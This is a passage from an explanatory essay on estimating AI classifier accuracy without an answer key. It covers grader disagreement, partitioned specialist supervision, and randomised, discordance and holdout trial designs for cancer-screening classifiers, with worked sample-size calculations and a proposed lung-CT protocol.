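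Asking another model is of limited help, because two models can be wrong on the same questions. On the questions both models answered, Zhang and colleagues found 159 cases in which both were consistently wrong, about 3.5 times as many as they would expect if the models erred independently. Some questions are presumably harder for every model, and some official answers could be wrong, as several were in the physics test. The researchers treat the exam answers as correct, but the questions on which both models consistently disagree with the official answer would be a good place to look for mistakes in the answer key.

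Disagreement between graders reveals more about their accuracy than agreement does. Suppose two graders make yes-or-no judgements about the same 100 answers and disagree on 30. One of them must be wrong each time, so at least one grader made 15 or more errors and can't be more than 85% accurate. Their agreement on the other 70 doesn't limit their accuracy on those answers, because they could both be right or both be wrong. *Logical Consistency Between Disagreeing Experts And Its Role In AI Safety* (Corrada-Emmanuel, 2025) uses this asymmetry to test graders without an answer key. A companion paper, *No-Knowledge Alarms for Misaligned LLMs-as-Judges* (2025), adds that when graders conflict with a supplied key, logic alone can't settle which is wrong.

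### Specialists who can only rule answers out

Sometimes no single expert can answer a question, but several experts can each answer part of it. A heart specialist might not know what is wrong with a patient but still be sure it isn't heart disease. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) shows how to estimate a model's accuracy from such partial answers.

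Suppose each question has *K* possible answers, only one of them right, and there is a specialist for each answer. For every question, the researchers pick one specialist at random and ask whether the right answer is in that person's field. A "yes" identifies the right answer, and a "no" rules out one wrong answer. Because the specialist is picked at random, each of the *K* − 1 wrong answers is equally likely to be the one ruled out.

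Now consider only the questions with a "no". If the model is right, it can't have chosen the option that the specialist ruled out. If it is wrong, it chose one of the *K* − 1 wrong options, and the chance that the specialist ruled out that particular one is 1 / (*K* − 1). So if *A* is the model's accuracy, the share of its answers that specialists rule out is:

*r* = (1 − *A*) / (*K* − 1)

Rearranging this gives the accuracy:

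*A* = 1 − (*K* − 1) × *r*

With four options, specialists catch on average one in three of the model's errors. If they rule out 10% of its answers, its true error rate is about 30% and its accuracy about 70%, an estimate that doesn't require anyone to know the right answer to any of the questions.

Each partial answer carries less information than a full one, so matching the precision of *n* full answers takes *n* × (1 + (*K* − 2) / *A*) partial ones, where *K* is the number of options and *A* is the model's accuracy. For a model with 70% accuracy, replacing 100 full answers takes about 390 partial ones with four options and about 1,240 with ten. Yin and colleagues also used the estimated accuracy to choose between designs for AI agents, and the chosen agents performed better.

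The formula works only if the specialist is chosen at random. In practice, a hospital would tend to consult the specialist whose field looked most relevant. If that specialist always covered the most tempting wrong answer, and the model gave that answer whenever it was wrong, specialists would catch every error instead of one in three. They would rule out 30% of the answers from a model with 70% accuracy, and the formula would put its accuracy at 10%.

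The specialists must also be right. If each one fails to recognise 10% of the cases in their own field, about 3% of the "no" answers will rule out the correct option. As in the physics test, a model that chose the correct option in those cases would lose credit because of its examiners' mistakes. With four options, a flawless model's estimated accuracy would be about 90%.

Partitioned supervision therefore works when people collectively know the answer but no one person does. A panel of specialists could help test whether a program names the right disease, but not whether it recognises harmless cancers, because no specialist can reliably rule out either "harmless" or "progressive" at diagnosis.

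## Ways to test a classifier that sees more than its examiners

When no expert can say which cancers are harmless, nobody can mark a classifier's individual answers right or wrong. Researchers can still compare how people fare when doctors act on those answers and when they don't. Hot, Bossuyt and colleagues (2021) observe in *Randomized test-treatment studies with an outlook on adaptive designs* that a randomised trial may be the only way to learn how useful a test is if there is no reliable reference to check it against. Such trials are large and slow, but each easier alternative has its own drawbacks.

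### Randomising who gets the classifier

The most direct test is to randomly assign people to screening with or without the classifier and compare death rates in the two groups. This doesn't require anyone to decide which cancers were harmless. If the classifier mostly finds harmless cancers, the death rates will be about the same.

The European prostate trial shows how small the difference can be. After 23 years, prostate cancer had killed 1.4% of the screening group and 1.6% of the control group. A new trial should have a good chance of detecting a gap like that. Researchers usually ask for 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it is real, and a 5% significance level, meaning a 5% chance of a false alarm if it is not. Elzner, Pepić and colleagues (2025), in *Sample size recalculation based on the overall success rate*, give the standard formula for the number of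 people in each group:

*n* = [1.96 × √(2*p̄*(1 − *p̄*)) + 0.84 × √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂))]² / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

Here *p*₁ is 0.014, *p*₂ is 0.016, and *p̄* is their average, 0.015. The 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level and the 0.84 from 80% power.

- The first term is 1.96 × √0.02955 = 0.3369.
- The second is 0.84 × √0.02955 = 0.1444.
- Their sum is 0.4813, and its square is 0.2317.
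- Dividing by 0.002², or 0.000004, gives about 58,000 people per group.

At that size, researchers would expect about 812 deaths in one group and 928 in the other. The gap of 116 is only somewhat larger than the roughly 82 that chance alone could produce in either direction.

That calculation compares screening with no screening. The effect would probably be smaller in a trial that compares a classifier with ordinary reading. If the death rates were 1.5% and 1.6%, each group would need about 240,000 people and decades of follow-up. That is slightly more people than each reading method will have in England's EDITH trial.

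Trials of tests are often far too small, even when the outcome is common. Hot and colleagues describe a trial that compared two ways of examining 126 patients with swallowing problems. Pneumonia developed in 18.4% of one group and 12% of the other, but the trial would have needed 986 patients to detect a difference of that size reliably. As a partial remedy, Elzner's team proposes that researchers check partway through how common the outcome is in the two groups combined, without looking at either separately, and recruit more people if their original guess was wrong.

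If the groups end up with the same death rate, the trial won't show why. The classifier may be no better than the experts, doctors may have ignored it, or treatment may not work.

### Randomising only the disagreements

Most of the 58,000 people in each group tell the researchers nothing about whether the classifier is better than the experts. If both call a scan normal, the person goes home in either group. If both call it suspicious, the person has the same further tests in either group. The expected difference in outcome is zero, so the whole difference between the groups must come from the people on whom the classifier and the experts disagree. If they disagree on a share *d* of people:

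difference among disagreements = overall difference / *d*

In an invented example, the classifier and the radiologists disagree on 5% of people, and the overall death rates are again 1.4% and 1.6%. The difference of 0.2 percentage points becomes 4 points among those people, such as 10% against 14%. By the same formula, a trial of only those people needs about 1,035 in each group. To find all 2,070, the researchers must have about 41,000 scans read by both the classifier and the radiologists, which is fewer than the 116,000 people in the full trial.

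Hooper, Díaz-Ordaz and colleagues (2011) call this a "randomised discordance trial" in *Comparing diagnostic tests and biomarkers*, and report that in one published case it needed about a quarter as many recruits as a conventional trial. Elzner and colleagues work through a case based on a Dutch study of two tests for blocked fallopian tubes. They assume that the tests disagree on 8.4% of women, and that 58% of those women will have a baby if doctors follow one test and 48% if they follow the other. On these assumptions, a discordance trial would have to test 9,286 women and randomise 780 of them, while a conventional trial would need about 111,000 women.

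Elzner's team used the lowest disagreement rate that the two tests' accuracies allow. If the tests made their errors independently, they would disagree on about 21% of women. The better test would be right in only about 70% of those disagreements, so part of its advantage would cancel out, and the trial would need about 23,000 women.

A classifier's two kinds of disagreement with radiologists are worth analysing separately, as Hot and colleagues recommend, because a program could be right in one kind and dangerously wrong in the other. When the classifier flags a scan that radiologists call normal, the trial tests whether investigating the flag helps. When radiologists find a cancer that the classifier rates as harmless, the trial tests whether that patient can safely avoid treatment.

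The design can't detect mistakes that the classifier and the experts share. If both flag the same harmless cancer, the patient is overdiagnosed in either group and never enters the comparison. A classifier could outperform the experts in such a trial while the screening programme continued to overdiagnose people at nearly the same rate.

There are also practical problems. *Diagnostic randomized controlled trials* warns that staff will know which patients had conflicting results and may treat them differently, and that people may be reluctant to join a trial once they hear that their tests disagree. Such patients may also differ from everyone else. Hooper and colleagues recommend randomising people before the tests, so that nobody can use the results to decide who joins. With the right analysis, this doesn't reduce precision.

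Another way to limit these problems is random disclosure, in which everyone has both tests but doctors see only one result, chosen at random. Hot and colleagues give the example of 150 pregnant women whose babies seemed to be growing too slowly. All had an ultrasound measurement of blood flow in the umbilical cord, but doctors saw it for only half of them. This method suits software especially well, because a program can read an existing scan and store its answer without showing it to anyone. Researchers can then follow the people whose flags were hidden to learn what happens when nobody acts on a flag, information that ordinary medical records rarely contain.

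### Delaying treatment: the COMET trial

Researchers could test a program designed to recognise harmless cancers by leaving the cancers it labels harmless untreated. Doctors can justify this only if they already doubt that the patients need immediate treatment, as many now do for low-risk ductal carcinoma in situ (DCIS), abnormal cells confined to the milk ducts. EORTC, a European cancer research organisation, says in *Early results from a trial of active surveillance for low-risk DCIS* that about four in five cases will never become invasive or life-threatening. But the true share is uncertain. In *Leveraging endocrine sensitivity in ER-positive DCIS*, Semba, Childs and colleagues (2026) cite small studies in which 25% to 60% of untreated cases became invasive over 9 to 24 years.

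The American COMET trial, reported in *Active Monitoring With or Without Endocrine Therapy* (2024), randomly assigned 957 women with low-risk DCIS to active monitoring or usual care, which meant surgery, with radiotherapy or hormone-blocking drugs if appropriate. Monitored women had regular check-ups, could take the same drugs, and could have surgery if the disease progressed. After two years, doctors had found invasive cancer in the same breast in 5.9% of the usual-care group and 4.2% of the monitoring group, according to *Imaging Ductal Carcinoma In Situ in the Era of De-Escalation*. The trial therefore met its goal of showing that monitoring was not unacceptably worse.

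The lower rate doesn't mean that monitoring prevents cancer. When surgeons remove DCIS, pathologists examine the tissue and sometimes find a small invasive cancer that was already there. In a monitored woman, the same cancer isn't counted until a check-up finds it. So the trial's main outcome depends partly on how closely doctors looked, as do the selective labels in hospital records.

Among women who had the care they were assigned, the two-year rate was 8.7% with surgery and 3.1% with monitoring. From these rates, and after allowing for the hormone-blocking drugs, Thorat (2025) estimates in *COMETgazing* that about half of the invasive cancers already present would either stay undetected for more than two years or shrink. Only those that shrink or never cause symptoms would be overdiagnosed, and two years is too short to tell them from cancers that progress slowly. Women who accepted their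 assigned care are also no longer a random group.

Two years is also a short follow-up for DCIS. Thorat cites an earlier trial in which progression to invasive cancer took a median of 4.9 years among women who had no further treatment after surgery. Most of the cancers counted in COMET so far were probably present at the start, so the trial has barely begun to test whether untreated DCIS becomes dangerous.

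Crossover makes the comparison harder still. Only 52% of the women assigned to surgery had it. Suppose that invasive cancer would eventually develop in 10% of monitored women and 2% of women who have surgery. If the other 48% of the surgery group choose monitoring, that group's rate will be 5.8%, and the trial will measure a gap of about 4 percentage points instead of the true 8. The trial succeeds if it finds little difference, so this error favours monitoring. In the ProtecT prostate trial, crossover was mainly in the other direction, from monitoring to treatment.

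A similar Dutch trial, LORD, had to give up randomisation after 73 patients and let women choose. About three-quarters chose monitoring. EORTC reports the results presented in March 2026, after about two years of follow-up on average. Invasive cancer had been found in 63 of 1,060 monitored women (6%) and 33 of 363 who had immediate surgery (9%), and 29 of those 33 cancers were found at the first operation. The cancers in monitored women averaged 9 millimetres, compared with 6 in the surgery group, but were no more aggressive. The trial has stopped because its protocol required this once 60 monitored women had invasive cancer, but the researchers are still following the patients.

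A Japanese trial, LORETTA, gave women the hormone-blocking drug tamoxifen instead of surgery and had no comparison group. *Imaging Ductal Carcinoma In Situ in the Era of De-Escalation* reports an estimated five-year rate of invasive cancer of 9.8%, above the 7% the researchers had set as acceptable. The 95% interval runs from 5.2% to 16.1%, so the true rate could be above or below 7%. In August 2026, Semba's team still listed COMET among the trials whose long-term results doctors need before they can routinely offer care without surgery.

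None of these trials tested a classifier, but a developer could use COMET to do so if the women's mammograms or biopsy slides from before randomisation are available. The classifier would score every woman from these, and researchers would then compare monitoring with surgery separately among women whose DCIS it classified as harmless and among the rest. If the classifier is right, monitoring should be as safe as surgery for the first group and less safe for the second. This would test the benefit of treatment directly, but it needs long follow-up, and the results would not apply to high-grade DCIS because COMET excluded women who had it.

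### Running the program on old scans

Developers can avoid the wait by using a finished trial. They freeze the program so that nobody can adjust it after seeing the results, then run it on the stored scans and compare its answers with what happened to the patients. The US lung trial took its first scans in 2002, and its participants have more than a decade of recorded diagnoses and deaths. This might take a few months.

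Running a program on old scans is a good way to find out whether it sees cancers that radiologists missed. If it marks a spot on a 2003 scan that radiologists called normal, and a tumour appears in that spot in 2006, the program was right about something they overlooked. Nobody treated the tumour during those three years, so the record also shows how it behaved when left alone.

Researchers can't tell from old records which of the cancers the original readers found were harmless, because doctors treated nearly all of them. The trial's comparison group doesn't fill this gap. Researchers know how many cancers that group had, but not which ones the program would have flagged, because those people never had CT scans for it to read.

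A program that reads biopsy slides avoids part of this problem, because both groups have tissue from the cancers that doctors diagnosed. Suppose that after long follow-up a screened group has 1,000 cancers and an unscreened group of the same size has 900. If the program can identify harmless cancers, the extra 100 should be cancers it labels harmless. It might label 150 cancers harmless in the screened group and 50 in the other, leaving 850 in each. A program that labelled cancers at random might label 15% harmless in each group, or 150 and 135, which would leave 85 of the extra 100 unexplained. In the US lung trial, one slow-growing type of tumour passed this kind of test, with 121 cases in the CT group and 46 in the X-ray group. The test can still mislead if a tumour that looks harmless at an early stage would look dangerous by the time symptoms led to a diagnosis.

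The developer must also check that the program was not trained on the scans used to test it. This is a risk with the US lung trial, since developers have already used its data to build prediction models. A program designed for modern scanners may also perform differently on images from 2003.

Pooling data from several old trials would help with small numbers. The OVERCAST project, which the National Cancer Institute approved for data access in January 2025, will pool records of diagnoses and deaths, but testing an image-reading program this way would also require the scans.

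### Keeping a random comparison group after release

Once every clinic uses a classifier, every later record reflects its effect. Hospitals can prevent this by introducing the classifier in stages and keeping a randomly chosen share of people on standard practice. *Holdouts set for safe predictive model updating* (2022) calls this share a holdout set. Doctors treat these people without seeing the score, so developers can use their outcomes to check the model or train its replacement. People who were scored but not treated are not a substitute for this group, because the score may be why doctors left them untreated.

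The holdout set must be large enough to train a reliable model, but everyone in it goes without a tool that might help. Suppose a health service screens 100,000 people and holds out *h* of them, that going without the score causes each of those *h* people 1 unit of harm, and that errors by a new model trained on them cause each of the others 25/*h* units.

| People in the holdout set | Harm from having no score | Harm from the new model's errors | Total |
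|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 24,975 | 25,075 |
| 1,600 | 1,600 | 1,538 | 3,138 |
| 10,000 | 10,000 | 225 | 10,225 |

With these invented costs, the best holdout set size is about 1,600 people, or 1.6% of the total. To also detect a difference in cancer deaths, the holdout set would need to be as large as the trial groups calculated above.

When outcomes take a long time to appear, the same people must stay in the holdout set through later rounds of screening. Otherwise any surplus of harmless cancers will disappear, as it might in MASAI and EDITH.

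*Ethical considerations of use of hold-out sets in clinical prediction model management* (2024) argues that a health service could sometimes justify a holdout set without individual consent. The predicted event should not cause immediate serious harm, and the patients should not already be vulnerable. Randomising whole clinics may offer further protection. Asking for volunteers avoids some ethical objections, but volunteers differ from other patients, so a model trained on their data could harm everyone else. The paper also warns that using holdout sets without consent could damage trust in the health system.

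The same paper points out that the more dangerous it is to go without a score, the more dangerous an inaccurate score is likely to be, so the case for a holdout set gets stronger along with the case against it.

Whether it is fair to withhold a classifier from some people would depend on what is already known about its benefits. When a screening classifier is first released, nobody knows whether the extra cancers it finds are worth finding. People in the holdout set still get the care that everyone had the year before, and few health services could equip every clinic at once. A lottery for who gets the classifier first is then easy to defend. It would be wrong to withhold a sepsis alarm that trials had shown to save lives, because a patient could die within hours. A holdout set for cancer screening should also end once there is good evidence that the classifier prevents deaths.

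Hospitals will need better records to run these tests. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) cites a review in which only 9% of AI health tools registered with the American regulator had a plan for monitoring after release. It proposes regular statistical tests for changes in patients and in accuracy, but notes that the true answers are often late, expensive or missing. *A global log for medical AI* (Noori, Boussina and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that records the model's version, inputs and output each time it is used, and later adds the patient's outcome.

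Noori's team tried the log on a program in a Swiss intensive care unit that warns of failing circulation or breathing. Staff ordered more laboratory tests after its alerts, so the program was changing the data that later versions would learn from. The team also found from the log that the predicted risk fell as a patient's last laboratory results got older, even in patients who deteriorated within the next eight hours. Researchers can use a log to find such problems, but they can't tell whether patients are better off without a comparison group.

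### How the tests compare

| Test | What it can establish | What it assumes | Time needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Randomise use of the classifier | Whether using it prevents deaths | The groups stay separate and are large enough | 10 to 20 years or more for slow cancers |
| Randomise the disagreements | Whether to follow the classifier or the experts when they differ | Knowing about the disagreement doesn't change care | Just as long, but with far fewer people |
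| Delay treatment | How cancers behave under monitoring | Check-ups catch progression in time, and few patients switch | 5 to 15 years for DCIS |
| Run it on archived scans | Whether it finds cancers that readers missed | The program has not learned from these scans, and they resemble new ones | Months |
| Keep a random comparison group | Whether the classifier still helps after release | The group stays without it | Months for hospital outcomes, decades for cancer deaths |

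Consistency checks are quicker than any of these methods, but they can only expose errors. Natural experiments, such as Denmark's staggered introduction of screening, depend on lucky timing.

### A protocol for a lesion no radiologist can see

Suppose a program marks spots on low-dose chest CT scans where radiologists see nothing, even when they know where to look. The radiologists can't settle whether the spots matter. A developer could combine several of the tests above as follows.

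1. **Use old scans first.** Freeze the program and run it on scans from a finished lung trial. If cancers appear no more often at the marked spots than elsewhere in similar lungs, stop.
2. **Recruit and randomise.** Ask 150,000 people who attend lung screening to join. Explain that the program may mark something nobody can verify, and that chance will decide whether they hear about it. Assign them to a "told" or "not told" group before anyone reads their scans.
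3. **Run the program on everyone.** A panel of radiologists checks each marked spot. If they can see a lesion, they tell the patient's doctor, whichever group the patient is in. Suppose that 1,500 people have a spot that remains invisible, 750 in each group.
4. **Act on half of the flags.** People in the told group have more detailed scans over the next year, and a biopsy if one of these shows a growth. The others continue with ordinary screening, so doctors can still treat a spot that grows large enough to see.
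5. **Set safety limits.** An independent committee compares the groups regularly and can reveal every hidden flag if the people who were not told are clearly doing worse.

If 10% of the people with hidden flags would die of lung cancer within 15 years, and telling them about the flags would cut this to 6%, the sample-size formula gives about 720 people per group.

The table shows three invented outcomes for the trial. Each cell gives the number for the told group, then the number for the other group.

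| | Program saves lives | Most of the cancers are harmless | Cancers are dangerous, but early treatment doesn't help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1: cancers diagnosed | 300 v 20 | 300 v 20 | 300 v 20 |
| Year 5: cancers diagnosed | 310 v 170 | 310 v 60 | 310 v 170 |
| Year 5: late-stage cancers | 20 v 60 | 10 v 12 | 20 v 60 |
| Year 15: cancers diagnosed | 340 v 300 | 340 v 120 | 340 v 300 |
| Year 15: lung cancer deaths | 45 v 75 | 30 v 32 | 75 v 75 |

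**At one year**, the researchers should count confirmed cancers, biopsies that found nothing, and serious complications. Few confirmed cancers or many complications would count against the program. Three hundred confirmed cancers would prove that it detects something radiologists can't, and a company would probably want to announce success at this point, but that result is the same in all three columns.

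**At five years**, they should compare total cancers and late-stage cancers. If the group that was not told has no more late-stage disease than the group that was, the program is probably finding harmless cancers. The surplus of diagnoses is still hard to interpret, because in the first column it is 140 cancers, or 47% of the 300 found in the first year, yet most of those are early diagnoses. Late-stage cancer is only a surrogate endpoint, and it can't distinguish the first column from the third.

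**At 15 years**, they should compare lung cancer deaths, deaths from any cause, and the remaining surplus of diagnoses. In the first column, the surplus has shrunk to 40, which suggests about 13% of the cancers found in the first year were harmless. In the second, the surplus is 220, which suggests 73% were harmless, and there is no clear difference in deaths. The second result would be evidence against the program's ability to pick out people who need help, even if it looked accurate in the first year.

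The results in the third column would count against using the program but not against its ability to detect cancer, since it correctly found cancers that went on to kill. The same program might become worth using if a better treatment were developed. With 75 deaths in each group, the 95% interval would run from about 26% fewer deaths to 35% more among those who were told. This would rule out the 40% reduction that the trial was designed to detect, but not a smaller benefit.

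By year 15 the developer will have replaced the program many times, but the stored scans would still be useful because this trial, unlike the old lung trials, would have CT scans from both groups. Researchers could run each new version on all the scans and find out within months whether the people it flagged had been better off for being told.
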